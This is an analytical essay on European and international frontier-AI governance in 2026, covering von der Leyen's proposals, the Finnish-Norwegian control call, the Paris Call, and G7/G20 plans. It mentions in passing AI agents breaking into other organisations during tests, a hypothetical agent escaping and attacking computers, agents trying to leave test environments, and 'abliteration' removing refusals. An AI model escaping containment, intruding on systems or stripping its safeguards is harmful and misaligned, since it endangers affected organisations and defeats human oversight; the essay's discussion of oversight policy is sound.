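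Slower development of frontier AI would also hurt European companies less than American ones. A report that von der Leyen received in November counted 59 prominent AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, including the United Kingdom, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*. In the September speech, she said Europe could get the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it.

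She sounded less relaxed when she presented the report on 30 November, saying that Europe had to speed up its work on the most advanced models and that access to them was a matter of geopolitical power. She pointed out that the United States had restricted foreign access in June and that China had proposed export controls on model parameters in October. Slowing down self-improving models and helping Europe catch up are compatible aims, but American companies could easily see the combination as self-serving.

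### Joint testing with Canada and the United Kingdom

Von der Leyen also wanted the EU to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners to evaluate and verify advanced models, improve AI security and give early warning of dangers. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney attended as her guest. She proposed turning the EU-Canada trade agreement into a wider alliance covering AI and cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Her call for early warning revived part of the plan she presented at Bletchley Park in 2023.

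Canada and the United Kingdom were sensible choices, since both belong to the international network of testing institutes and the British institute has the most experienced team in Europe. But testers also need access to models, and the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to theirs until 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The EU, Canada and Britain can pool staff and methods, but the US government can still decide whether they see a new American model before its release.

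### Did the laboratories accept the invitation?

Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories. In early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place, and no list of participants or result was known. TRT Haber's account of her 30 November press conference did not mention the meeting. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) did not mention it either in covering her 3 December video message, which called for clear rules and human control. The meeting may have taken place privately, but the Commission had publicised the invitation and would have had good reason to publicise a result.

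European leaders heard from AI companies on occasions other than the meeting von der Leyen had announced. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton contributed to an informal meeting of EU leaders in Dublin, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also joined the Paris Call, a declaration that Emmanuel Macron organised in November.

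### Three demands from Finland and Norway

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched their own initiative on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The short text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
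2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

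Unlike von der Leyen five days earlier, the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. They also said that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This probably helped attract governments such as Kenya's, since governments had put capacity building first in their submissions before the Geneva talks.

The first demand, a duty to test models before release, would not by itself have prevented the incidents that prompted it, because the agents broke into other organisations during tests. About 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, addressed this more directly in an open letter on 13 October. They wanted developers to isolate models from outside networks at first, with independent oversight of the tests. They also proposed an international registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public.

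Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential danger. Even if he is right, better isolation would be a good remedy for such failures.

It is also unclear who would make the tests mandatory. The AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Elsewhere, governments would have to pass similar laws or persuade companies to accept the duty, and the signatories did not commit to either.

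### What the signatories left undefined

The leaders did not create a UN agency, set thresholds or establish a global testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Governments would have to negotiate all of these. Some press accounts made the plan sound firmer. For instance, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out inspections, whereas the signatories wrote only of standards and of enabling verification.

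Governments would find the thresholds particularly hard to agree on. Suppose they decided to meet whenever a model could break into a power grid's control system without human help. They would need to choose a realistic practice system, decide how many attempts the model gets and appoint someone to run the test. These choices heavily affect the results, so the same model could cross the threshold under one set of rules but not another.

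The signatories also did not say whether governments, once they had met, should restrict the model, share defences against it or only exchange information. These gaps made the text easier to sign, but they postponed the decisions that governments are most likely to disagree about.

### Who signed at launch

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The numbers differ because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, and because von der Leyen does not represent a country:

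22 leaders − 1 second Finnish signature − 1 Commission President = 20 countries

A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries plus the Commission. That figure probably counts Finland twice, although another country could have joined in the meantime.

| Group | European signatories on 21 September |
|---|---|
| EU institution | Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission |
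| EU member states | Denmark (Mette Frederiksen), Estonia (Kristen Michal), Finland (Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo), Germany (Friedrich Merz), Ireland (Micheál Martin), Latvia (Edgars Rinkēvičs), Netherlands (Rob Jetten), Spain (Pedro Sánchez) |
| Other European countries | Iceland (Kristrún Frostadóttir), Moldova (Maia Sandu), Norway (Jonas Gahr Støre), Türkiye (Hakan Fidan, foreign minister) |

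The other eight countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

Eight of the 27 EU member states signed the statement at launch. France, Italy and Poland did not sign, nor did the United Kingdom or Switzerland, the host of the next AI summit. The statement remained open to other leaders, so some of these countries may have joined later.

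Governments that did not sign were not necessarily opposed. France launched the Paris Call seven weeks later, with Finland, Norway and the Netherlands among its supporters, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United Kingdom agreed a joint statement with Norway on 12 November that covered AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both governments were evidently willing to work with the organisers in other ways.

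Von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission. The published text mentions no approval by the Council of the EU, which the Council's lawyers consider necessary even for non-binding texts of this kind. Without that approval, her signature shows the Commission's position but not that of all 27 member governments. The Straits Times nevertheless counted the European Union among the supporters.

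### The American and Chinese talks

Neither the United States nor China signed. Stubb and Støre launched their initiative three days before Trump was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping, and Stubb said that guardrails would be in both countries' interest, according to the Romanian news site DCNews, citing Politico. Senior American and Chinese representatives had already met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety.

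On 25 September, after the leaders' meeting, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Europe was not part of these talks.

Europeans could still benefit from talks between the United States and China. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, for example, a direct channel could help Beijing recognise that the attack was an accident before retaliating, but European governments would depend on Washington or Beijing to tell them about it. The two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so any limits they agreed between themselves could settle much of what the Finnish and Norwegian leaders wanted the whole UN to discuss.

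### Virkkunen's answer to Washington

Trump dismissed fears of an existential risk from AI as a hoax and opposed global regulation, according to the Armenian-language site mitk.am. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied at a conference in Brussels on 29 September. She acknowledged that Washington did not want international rules because it feared they would hold back innovation. She argued that regulation that supports innovation also provides a good basis for it, because people need to trust the technology.

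She said the EU would keep seeking international agreements on AI safety and security while continuing to enforce its own rules. She also wanted national AI safety bodies to work together more closely.

Her argument about trust is reasonable for products such as medical software, which hospitals may not buy if they consider it unsafe. Soares and Jahangir also report the American objection that slowing down could give China an advantage, which her argument does not address. An international agreement would address that objection better than the AI Act because it could bind Chinese companies too, but only if each side could check that the other was complying.

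Virkkunen has not always argued so strongly for international rules. On 9 October she told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, CNA reported. She may have meant that the Commission needs no further powers within the EU. But the scientists who signed the October letter had good reason to want more than the Act, because it may not cover a model that escapes during testing and cannot control a model that a company keeps out of the European market.

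### Why leaders compared AI with nuclear energy

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred such a body within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its link to the UN. The signatories' text does not mention the IAEA.

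The IAEA has promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology since 1957 and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare the material they have, and inspectors check the declarations using measurements, seals and cameras. This combination of help and control appeals to countries that want both access to AI and protection from it.

Von der Leyen's position had moved a long way since 2023. In September of that year, she asked for a scientific panel like the one on climate change, according to HotNews' *Șefa Comisiei Europene spune că ar trebui înființat un organism mondial*. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does much of what such a panel would do. An institution able to set standards and support verification would go considerably further.

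### Could inspectors verify what a model can do?

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a bomb needs physical material that they can weigh. A trained AI model is a set of computer files that someone can copy to another country without removing anything from the original data centre.

The large data centres used to train frontier models are easier to find. Inspectors could count the chips and check how a company uses them, which would help enforce a limit on computing power. But the Finnish and Norwegian leaders proposed thresholds for capabilities, so inspectors would also have to test the models, and the results of such tests are uncertain.

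The signatories propose giving qualified evaluators enough access and building on existing bodies. Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, four of the nine countries in the network of testing institutes, signed at launch, so the group already had some of the necessary expertise. That makes it plausible to verify models that companies declare. Inspectors could find a model that a company or an intelligence service had hidden only if they also monitored the data centres that could train or run it.

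### Would the leading states agree?

The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the IAEA despite their rivalry. This precedent strengthens Stubb's argument that the United States and China could accept common guardrails out of self-interest. He named biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and robots that kill without human command as the most serious dangers, and at least the first two could harm both countries.

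But the nuclear powers mainly wanted inspectors to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept the full inspections that other members do. An AI agency would have to ask more of the United States and China than the IAEA does, because they develop most of the models that cause concern and would need to be inspected themselves.

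Støre also suggested taking the subject to smaller groups. He hoped the G7 and the G20, under the United Kingdom's 2027 presidency, would take it up, because they are more focused than the UN. The G20 is more useful here because China is a member of it but not of the G7. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since said he intends to put AI at the forefront of the G20 presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

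Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been discussing another option, an international technology stability board, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. If Solomon has something similar in mind, the United States might accept the board more readily than an agency with inspectors, but governments would learn less about what companies were doing.

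### Who would enforce the rules?

The IAEA has no power to punish a country. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a response. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. An AI agency with the same powers would be even weaker against the United States and China, the two leading AI countries, because each could veto a response to its own violations.

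Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that politicians had lost control of AI companies, not the technology, cash.ch reported. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies would carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking, with possible prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

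Spielkamp is right that existing laws offer a faster route, but they have limits too. Because of the AI Act's 3% ceiling for model providers, a fine of €1 billion is possible only for a very large company:

€1 billion ÷ 3% ≈ €33.3 billion in annual turnover

His plan also depends on the American government, which has been reluctant to regulate these companies. Supporters of international control can reasonably answer that governments should enforce existing laws while they negotiate. Virkkunen took this position for the EU, and the scientists likewise asked companies to isolate dangerous models immediately rather than wait for a formal regime.

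The scientists' incident registry might be the easiest part to start with, since governments could create one without inspectors or a vote in the Security Council. The Commission could contribute what it learns under the AI Act, but it would first need confidentiality agreements with regulators outside the EU. American companies would still decide whether to report incidents that fall outside European law, until US law required them to.

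## From the Évian G7 to the Paris Call and Dublin, June to December 2026

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders addressed all members of the UN in September. France worked with a much smaller group of governments and company heads, first at the G7 summit in Évian in June and then in Paris in November. The Paris meeting ended with a declaration signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, but not by the EU.

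### The G7 meeting at Évian

France chaired the G7 in 2026. On 12 June, a few days before the summit, Emmanuel Macron and Mark Carney agreed to work together on France's priorities, including "robust coordination on AI safety", according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026).

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had taken its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Trump administration directed it to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Two days later, Carney said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers (Newsday, 2026). America's partners therefore arrived in Évian no longer sure they could get access to frontier models, a more basic worry than how to test them.

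The leaders met the heads of AI laboratories on 17 June, as the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) records. Ursula von der Leyen appealed for cooperation between the EU and the United States.

Évian seems to have produced less on AI than on some other subjects. A month later, French and German ministers cited commitments G7 leaders had made there on critical raw materials, but none on AI. This evidence is only indirect, but it fits the Élysée's description of the November meeting as a continuation of the Évian talks to discuss concrete progress.

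### What France and Germany agreed in July

French and German ministers met in Augustusburg, in eastern Germany, on 17 July. The conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) contain three sentences on AI safety. INESIA and its German counterpart, which was still weeks away from its formal launch, were to share best practices and build their skills by exchanging knowledge and expertise.

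Germany did not belong to the international network of testing institutes, but the agreement would give German testers a close link to INESIA, which represents France there.

The ministers promised to "contribute to European efforts in this field" but did not mention the AI Office, the Commission or the AI Act in the passage on AI safety. Elsewhere in the conclusions they addressed the Commission directly, for instance by asking it to update its guidelines on protecting elections from risks on online platforms. The difference may be because both testing institutes belong to national governments and work partly on national security. But the wording left open whether the AI Office would take part in the exchanges or only hear about the results.

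The conclusions focus much more on developing AI than on making it safe. France and Germany wanted to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology suppliers, build data centres and help smaller industrial companies adopt AI. They also supported the European Frontier AI initiative, a plan to strengthen European work on the most advanced models through computing power, research, skilled people and investment, and expected a third member state to join it by the end of the summer.

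Both governments also called for the EU to be more ambitious in simplifying its rules, especially digital ones, and to strictly limit new administrative burdens. France and Germany would probably have resisted a proposal from Brussels for additional AI duties that summer.

Another passage could affect who speaks for Europe on AI, although it does not mention AI. France and Germany wanted to reform how the EU organises its external action so that it could respond faster and with better coordination. They suggested that EU leaders ask the Council presidency in October to start a review and report by the end of 2026. It would cover the roles of the Commission, the High Representative and the EEAS.

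### The Paris meeting of 9 November

Macron hosted the Paris meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The roughly 50 participants, many of whom joined by video, included heads of government as well as the AI practitioners, researchers and industry figures mentioned three days earlier in Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

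The Élysée's communiqué lists the following participants besides France:

- leaders from eight countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent
- representatives of the UN and the OECD
- the heads of seven companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Sakana AI
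- researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, and civil society groups

Accounts of who represented each country differ slightly. The Élysée says heads of state or government represented all eight countries, whereas cash.ch mentions only "representatives" of Bahrain and Sierra Leone. It also lists the Finnish prime minister among the participants, although President Alexander Stubb afterwards confirmed Finland's support for the declaration.

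Bessent's attendance was notable because his government opposes global regulation of AI and a treasury secretary is an unusual choice for a meeting on AI safety. Sending him let the United States take part in the discussion without committing to its result.

France, Finland and the Netherlands were the only EU member states to take part. The list does not include Germany and Italy, the other two EU members of the G7, or the EU itself. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan and the German news agency dpa both reported that no official EU representative was listed, which Al Bayan contrasted with the Union's role in making common rules. No public explanation from Paris or Brussels is known.

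### Who signed the Paris Call

The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published the next day in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

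| | At the meeting | On the list of six signatories | On the Dutch government's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU member states** | | | |
| Finland, France, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Other European countries** | | | |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Countries outside Europe** | | | |
| Bahrain, Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone | Yes | No | Yes |
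| United States | Yes | No | No |
| **European Union** | No | No | No |

The shorter list is more likely to be correct for 9 November. The Dutch list consists of France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so an official may have treated everyone present as a signatory. Al Bayan reported the same six countries as Stanciuc. The British and Japanese prime ministers' statements after the meeting, as Libnanews (2026) summarised them, supported cooperation without mentioning a signature.

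Some evidence also supports the Dutch version. The Netherlands signed the Call and should know who else did. The Dutch list of companies was clearly not copied from an attendance list, because it includes three firms missing from the Élysée's list of participants and leaves out Sakana AI, which attended. The Call remained open to new signatories, but as of early December none were known to have joined later.

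The United Kingdom refused to sign the statement from the first Paris summit in 2025 partly because, it said, the text did not deal adequately with national security. The Paris Call specifically mentions cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, so if the United Kingdom did not sign it, its reasons must have been different.

Ten companies signed, according to Stanciuc. Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia joined the seven that had attended. The Dutch list has nine because it omits Sakana AI. Three of the ten are based in the EU: Mistral AI in France, Black Forest Labs in Germany and Domyn in Italy. Two of the three therefore accepted commitments that their own governments had not signed. In Seoul, Mistral had been the only EU company to make safety commitments.

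Stanciuc reported that Google, Meta and China did not sign. Musk's company xAI is also missing from both lists of signatories. All three American companies had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024.

Macron wrote afterwards that the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities (translation from NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). That was an overstatement, since the United States took part but did not sign.

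### What the signatories promised

The Call has three main parts.

**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers promise to set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include testing methods and results. They want the international network of testing institutes to help make results comparable between countries.

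This part gives the EU a possible way into the work despite its absence, because the AI Office belongs to that network.

**Responsibility.** Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use.

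In the text, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including through "abliteration", which alters a model's internal parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The signatories want to address this while keeping the benefits of models that anyone can download. This balance mattered to several of the companies because Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs release such models and Hugging Face distributes them.

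Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The clause is meant to protect victims and give companies legal certainty.

**Incidents and warnings.** The signatories promise to share information and build early warning systems covering serious cyber incidents, losses of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A plausible example of a precursor is an AI agent that tries but fails to leave its test environment. Governments also commit to confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

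The early warning systems resemble what von der Leyen proposed at Bletchley Park three years earlier. But the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", without creating a new body.

The French presidency said this was the first declaration to bring together company commitments to an international, coordinated response to the risks of advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). That claim needs a narrow reading because sixteen companies had already made their own commitments in Seoul, and companies had taken part in the statement on safety testing at Bletchley Park. But in Paris, companies and governments signed the same text and divided the tasks between them.

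For France, which had given safety little space in its summit statement of February 2025, the Call was also a change of emphasis.

### How the Call compares with the AI Act

Much of the Call resembles duties that already apply in the EU. The table compares its main clauses with the AI Act and the Code of Practice.

| Paris Call | Closest EU rule | What the Call adds |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks | An effort to make methods comparable between countries |
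| Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository | Providers report to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information | Public comparison of results |
| Support for independent evaluation where appropriate | Signatories of the Code normally have to use independent evaluators | Little within the EU |
| Shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | Safeguards for models that are not on the market |
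| Sharing of serious incidents and warning signs | Providers must report serious incidents, with deadlines in the Code | Earlier warnings, and exchanges between companies and between governments |
| Confidential channels for people who report systemic risks | EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the Act | Protection for concerns about dangers that may not break any rule |
| Clearer legal responsibility for large-scale damage | The Act provides for fines but not for compensation | Political support for better liability rules |

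The clause on shutdown mechanisms adds the most, because it covers training and internal use, and it is uncertain how far the AI Act applies to these. The signatories also refer to safety standards "across the model lifecycle", which begins long before a product reaches the market.

The promise is limited because developers can shut down only operations "within their control". OpenAI can switch off a model that runs in its own data centres, but Mistral has no way to do this once thousands of people have downloaded a model. A developer might also fail to reach a copy that an agent had made on someone else's computer.

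Public findings could help smaller European governments, which often lack the staff to test models themselves. The Finnish authorities, for example, could compare how well two models resist misuse before allowing public bodies to use them. But each signatory can decide which findings are sensitive, and those would often be the ones another government most needs to see.

The liability clause revives a subject the Commission dropped when it decided to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. Three EU governments have now endorsed the aim of clearer responsibility, at least for very large damage. They did not say which rules they would accept, and they did not ask the Commission for a new proposal.

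In other respects the Call is much weaker than the Act. It does not define a frontier model, so a company could argue that the promises do not apply to a particular model. The EU, by contrast, presumes systemic risk above a fixed amount of training compute. Developers also have more discretion over outside testing than they normally do under the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already signed the Code, so this part of the Call changes little for their models in the EU.

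The Call's main advantage over the AI Act is that its promises apply wherever a signatory develops a model, whereas the Act covers a company's conduct in relation to the EU market. A Canadian or Norwegian official can also cite the promises, although neither country has the Commission's powers over the company.

### No timetable and no sanctions

Libnanews reported that the French communiqué includes neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. The Call also has neither. The signatories did not say when the repository would open, who would run it or when they would meet again to check progress.

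CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks strong enforcement. Stanciuc added that the signatories had not agreed on shared limits on risk. Two developers could get the same worrying result from the same biological test and make opposite decisions about releasing their models without either breaking its promise.

The Call's signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognise. However, the home authorities of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the US government did not sign. In the EU, the authority for general-purpose models is the Commission, which is not a national body. France, Finland and the Netherlands could solve this problem by recognising the EU's rules as the relevant standards, but the text does not require them to.

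The signatories of the September appeal had wanted mandatory testing before deployment and suggested an international institution. The Paris signatories accepted less on both points, although Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and Bahrain had supported the appeal. In return, they gained the signatures of two leading American developers. The companies would probably not have signed the earlier demands so readily, because they would have lost some control over testing and release.

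A voluntary text can still have some effect. Employees, journalists and investors can compare a company's conduct with its public promises, and governments can later turn those promises into law, as the EU did with much of what companies had accepted in Seoul. A date for a first review would have made this easier.

### EU leaders in Dublin

The leaders of the EU's member states discussed AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November, four days after the Paris Call. Ireland hosted the meeting because it held the Council presidency. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton joined the discussion.

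The guests represented both industry and safety concerns. Mensch runs the EU's best-known developer of large models and has an interest in investment and manageable rules. Hinton had signed the scientists' October letter on safer testing. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026), the leaders discussed how Europe could build its AI industry while ensuring that companies develop the technology responsibly.

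These aims can support each other. European testers could more easily examine a frontier model from an EU-based developer, and Washington could not cut off their access as it did in June. But a government that has invested in a company may hesitate to ask regulators to delay its product, and European leaders will face that choice more often if their investment plans succeed.

The leaders decided to return to AI on 5 February 2027. That postponed any common position on the Paris Call, which only three of their governments had signed. They could also discuss the reform of external action that France and Germany had requested in July, if the presidency's report is ready by then.

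The industrial plans moved faster. On 2 December, in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency announced the launch of a public-private initiative whose stated purpose is to advance European research on "sovereign" AI, meaning technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The initials EFAI match those of the European Frontier AI initiative that France and Germany had promoted in July.

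On the same day, the Élysée published another "Paris call", for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness. This text is separate from the November declaration.

### The British plan for the G20

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting by video that he intended to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions. He also offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews.

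Burnham wants to advance international standards and encourage the use of AI against major global problems. His government linked cooperation on risk to possible benefits such as treatments for cancer and dementia. This combination should appeal to G20 members such as India, Brazil and South Africa, which would probably gain less from a programme devoted only to catastrophic risk.

The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a similarly practical approach in Paris. She supported more exchanges between countries on assessing risks and pointed to the expertise of Japan's institute. She also stressed that governments could choose different ways of monitoring models. If Burnham wants common standards, they will have to allow for such differences, because the G20 includes both the EU, which has a binding law, and the United States, which opposes global rules.

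The G20 would bring together several governments that were missing in Paris. China, Germany and Italy are members. The EU is also a member in its own right, so the Commission would not need an invitation from the host. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, are not individual members and would need one to speak for themselves.

The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Britain can put incident reporting or common tests on the agenda, but either the United States or China could keep them out of the final text. A shared method for reporting serious incidents might be a realistic first aim, since the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel between them for AI incidents.

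## What attendance and absence show about Europe's role

The EU endorsed every summit declaration from Bletchley Park to New Delhi but did not sign the Paris Call. Germany signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September 2026 without France, and France signed the Paris Call in November without Germany. Some commentators conclude from this record that Europe is the main author of the world's AI rules, while others conclude that it is a bystander.

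### Five questions to ask about a meeting

A list of names means little without some knowledge of how it came about. Five questions help, in this order:

1. Whom did the host invite? The British organisers planned Bletchley Park for about 100 people, so many countries probably never had the chance to refuse.
2. Who came, and at what rank? The fair comparison is with other guests at the same meeting. Most countries sent ministers and not leaders to Seoul, according to Brookings, so a European minister there was no snub.
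3. Who signed? Even this can be uncertain. BetaKit counted six governments behind the Paris Call, without Japan, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the supporters.
4. What did they promise? In the Paris Call, developers commit to strengthening their internal oversight, while the signatories will only study a new mechanism for international cooperation, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported. They could keep the second promise by holding a few meetings.
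5. What did they carry out? Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the Paris Call but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has a simple method for the fifth question. Its researchers select promises from a G7 summit and give each member +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partial progress and −1 for failure. They usually find that members keep most of the selected promises. But governments can score well by promising little, and the score can't show whether the summit caused them to act.

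The score also depends on the deadline. At Bletchley Park, Germany joined other governments in planning to invest in its own capacity to test AI. Germany formally announced a testing institute in August 2026, almost three years later. A researcher would probably score this −1 or 0 with a one-year deadline, but might give +1 with a three-year deadline.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table shows the rank of the European representatives at the main meetings and who signed. "Covered by the EU" means that the EU signed or spoke for its member states.

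| Meeting | EU | France | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Commission President; endorsed | Finance minister; endorsed | Economy minister; endorsed | Host; endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Commission vice-president, online; signed | Took part; signed | Took part; signed | Co-host; signed |
| Vilnius, September 2024 (AI convention) | Signed | Covered by the EU | Covered by the EU | Signed |
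| San Francisco, November 2024 (testing network) | Founding member | Founding member | Not a member | Founding member |
| Paris, February 2025 | Commission President; signed | Host; signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Commission executive vice-president; signed | President; signed | Signed | Signed |
| Évian G7, June 2026 (no joint declaration on access to AI) | Commission President | Host | Chancellor | Took part |
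| Geneva, July 2026 (UN talks, nothing to sign) | Director-General | Covered by the EU | Covered by the EU | Not covered by the EU |
| New York, September 2026 (call for control of frontier AI) | Commission President signed | Did not sign at launch | Chancellor signed | Did not sign at launch |
| US-China talks, September 2026 | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not listed | Host; signed | Not listed | Prime Minister, by video; probably did not sign |

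The number of texts a government signed is a misleading measure of its role in these meetings. Seven of the meetings produced a text that European governments could sign, and France and Germany each signed five in their own names. But France organised two of the seven and chose much of their agenda, while Germany hosted none.

The rank of attendees is similarly hard to interpret. Von der Leyen travelled to the meetings in England and France, while a lower-ranking official represented the EU in Seoul, New Delhi and Geneva. The difference might reflect the importance of the subjects, but a day trip from Brussels is also much easier to schedule than a flight to India.

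### Why absence is weak evidence

A European government or institution may miss a meeting for innocent reasons. The host may not have invited it, it may have no legal role there, another European may have spoken in its place, or it may have had a scheduling conflict. Refusing to sign can also be ambiguous. China's government signed nothing in Seoul but let the Chinese company Zhipu.ai join the safety commitments, which Brookings thought was probably a way to try out participation before the government committed itself.

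Macron and Scholz could have attended the Bletchley Park summit, but both sent ministers instead, and both governments endorsed the declaration. Macron was visiting Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan on the two days of the summit. A leader can move a foreign trip for something he considers vital, so his absence suggests that the summit was not his first priority. It suggests little more than that, since France went on to host the next full summit.

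The EU's absence from the Paris Call is harder to explain. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for frontier models, so it had a clear role. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed, but they could not commit the Commission, and there was no known scheduling conflict. A late draft could have made it hard to get the Council's approval in time, although the Council took only four days to give its approval before Bletchley Park.

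The German news agency dpa-AFX asked in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* whether Macron was bypassing the EU. He may have been, but HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* reports that von der Leyen attended his meeting on European technology at the Élysée three weeks later, so there was evidently no general rift. The Commission's absence is good evidence of poor coordination but weak evidence of anything else, because no invitation list has appeared to show whether France left it out or it chose not to come.

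The US-China talks were bilateral and concerned the two countries' own relations, so Japan, India and Canada were not there either. Europe's absence therefore shows nothing about its interest in AI safety, but it does show that Washington and Beijing thought they could discuss AI incidents without Europe. That matters if they later agree on limits that affect everyone.

### What research says about summits and EU influence

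Researchers who study EU foreign policy look beyond attendance. In *The European Union as a Global Actor* (2006), Charlotte Bretherton and John Vogler compared the EU's role in fields such as trade, the environment and security. They attributed its influence to the opportunities created by outside events, the weight its size and market give it, and its ability to agree on a policy and carry it out. They found that its influence varied greatly between fields and was generally greater in trade than in military matters.

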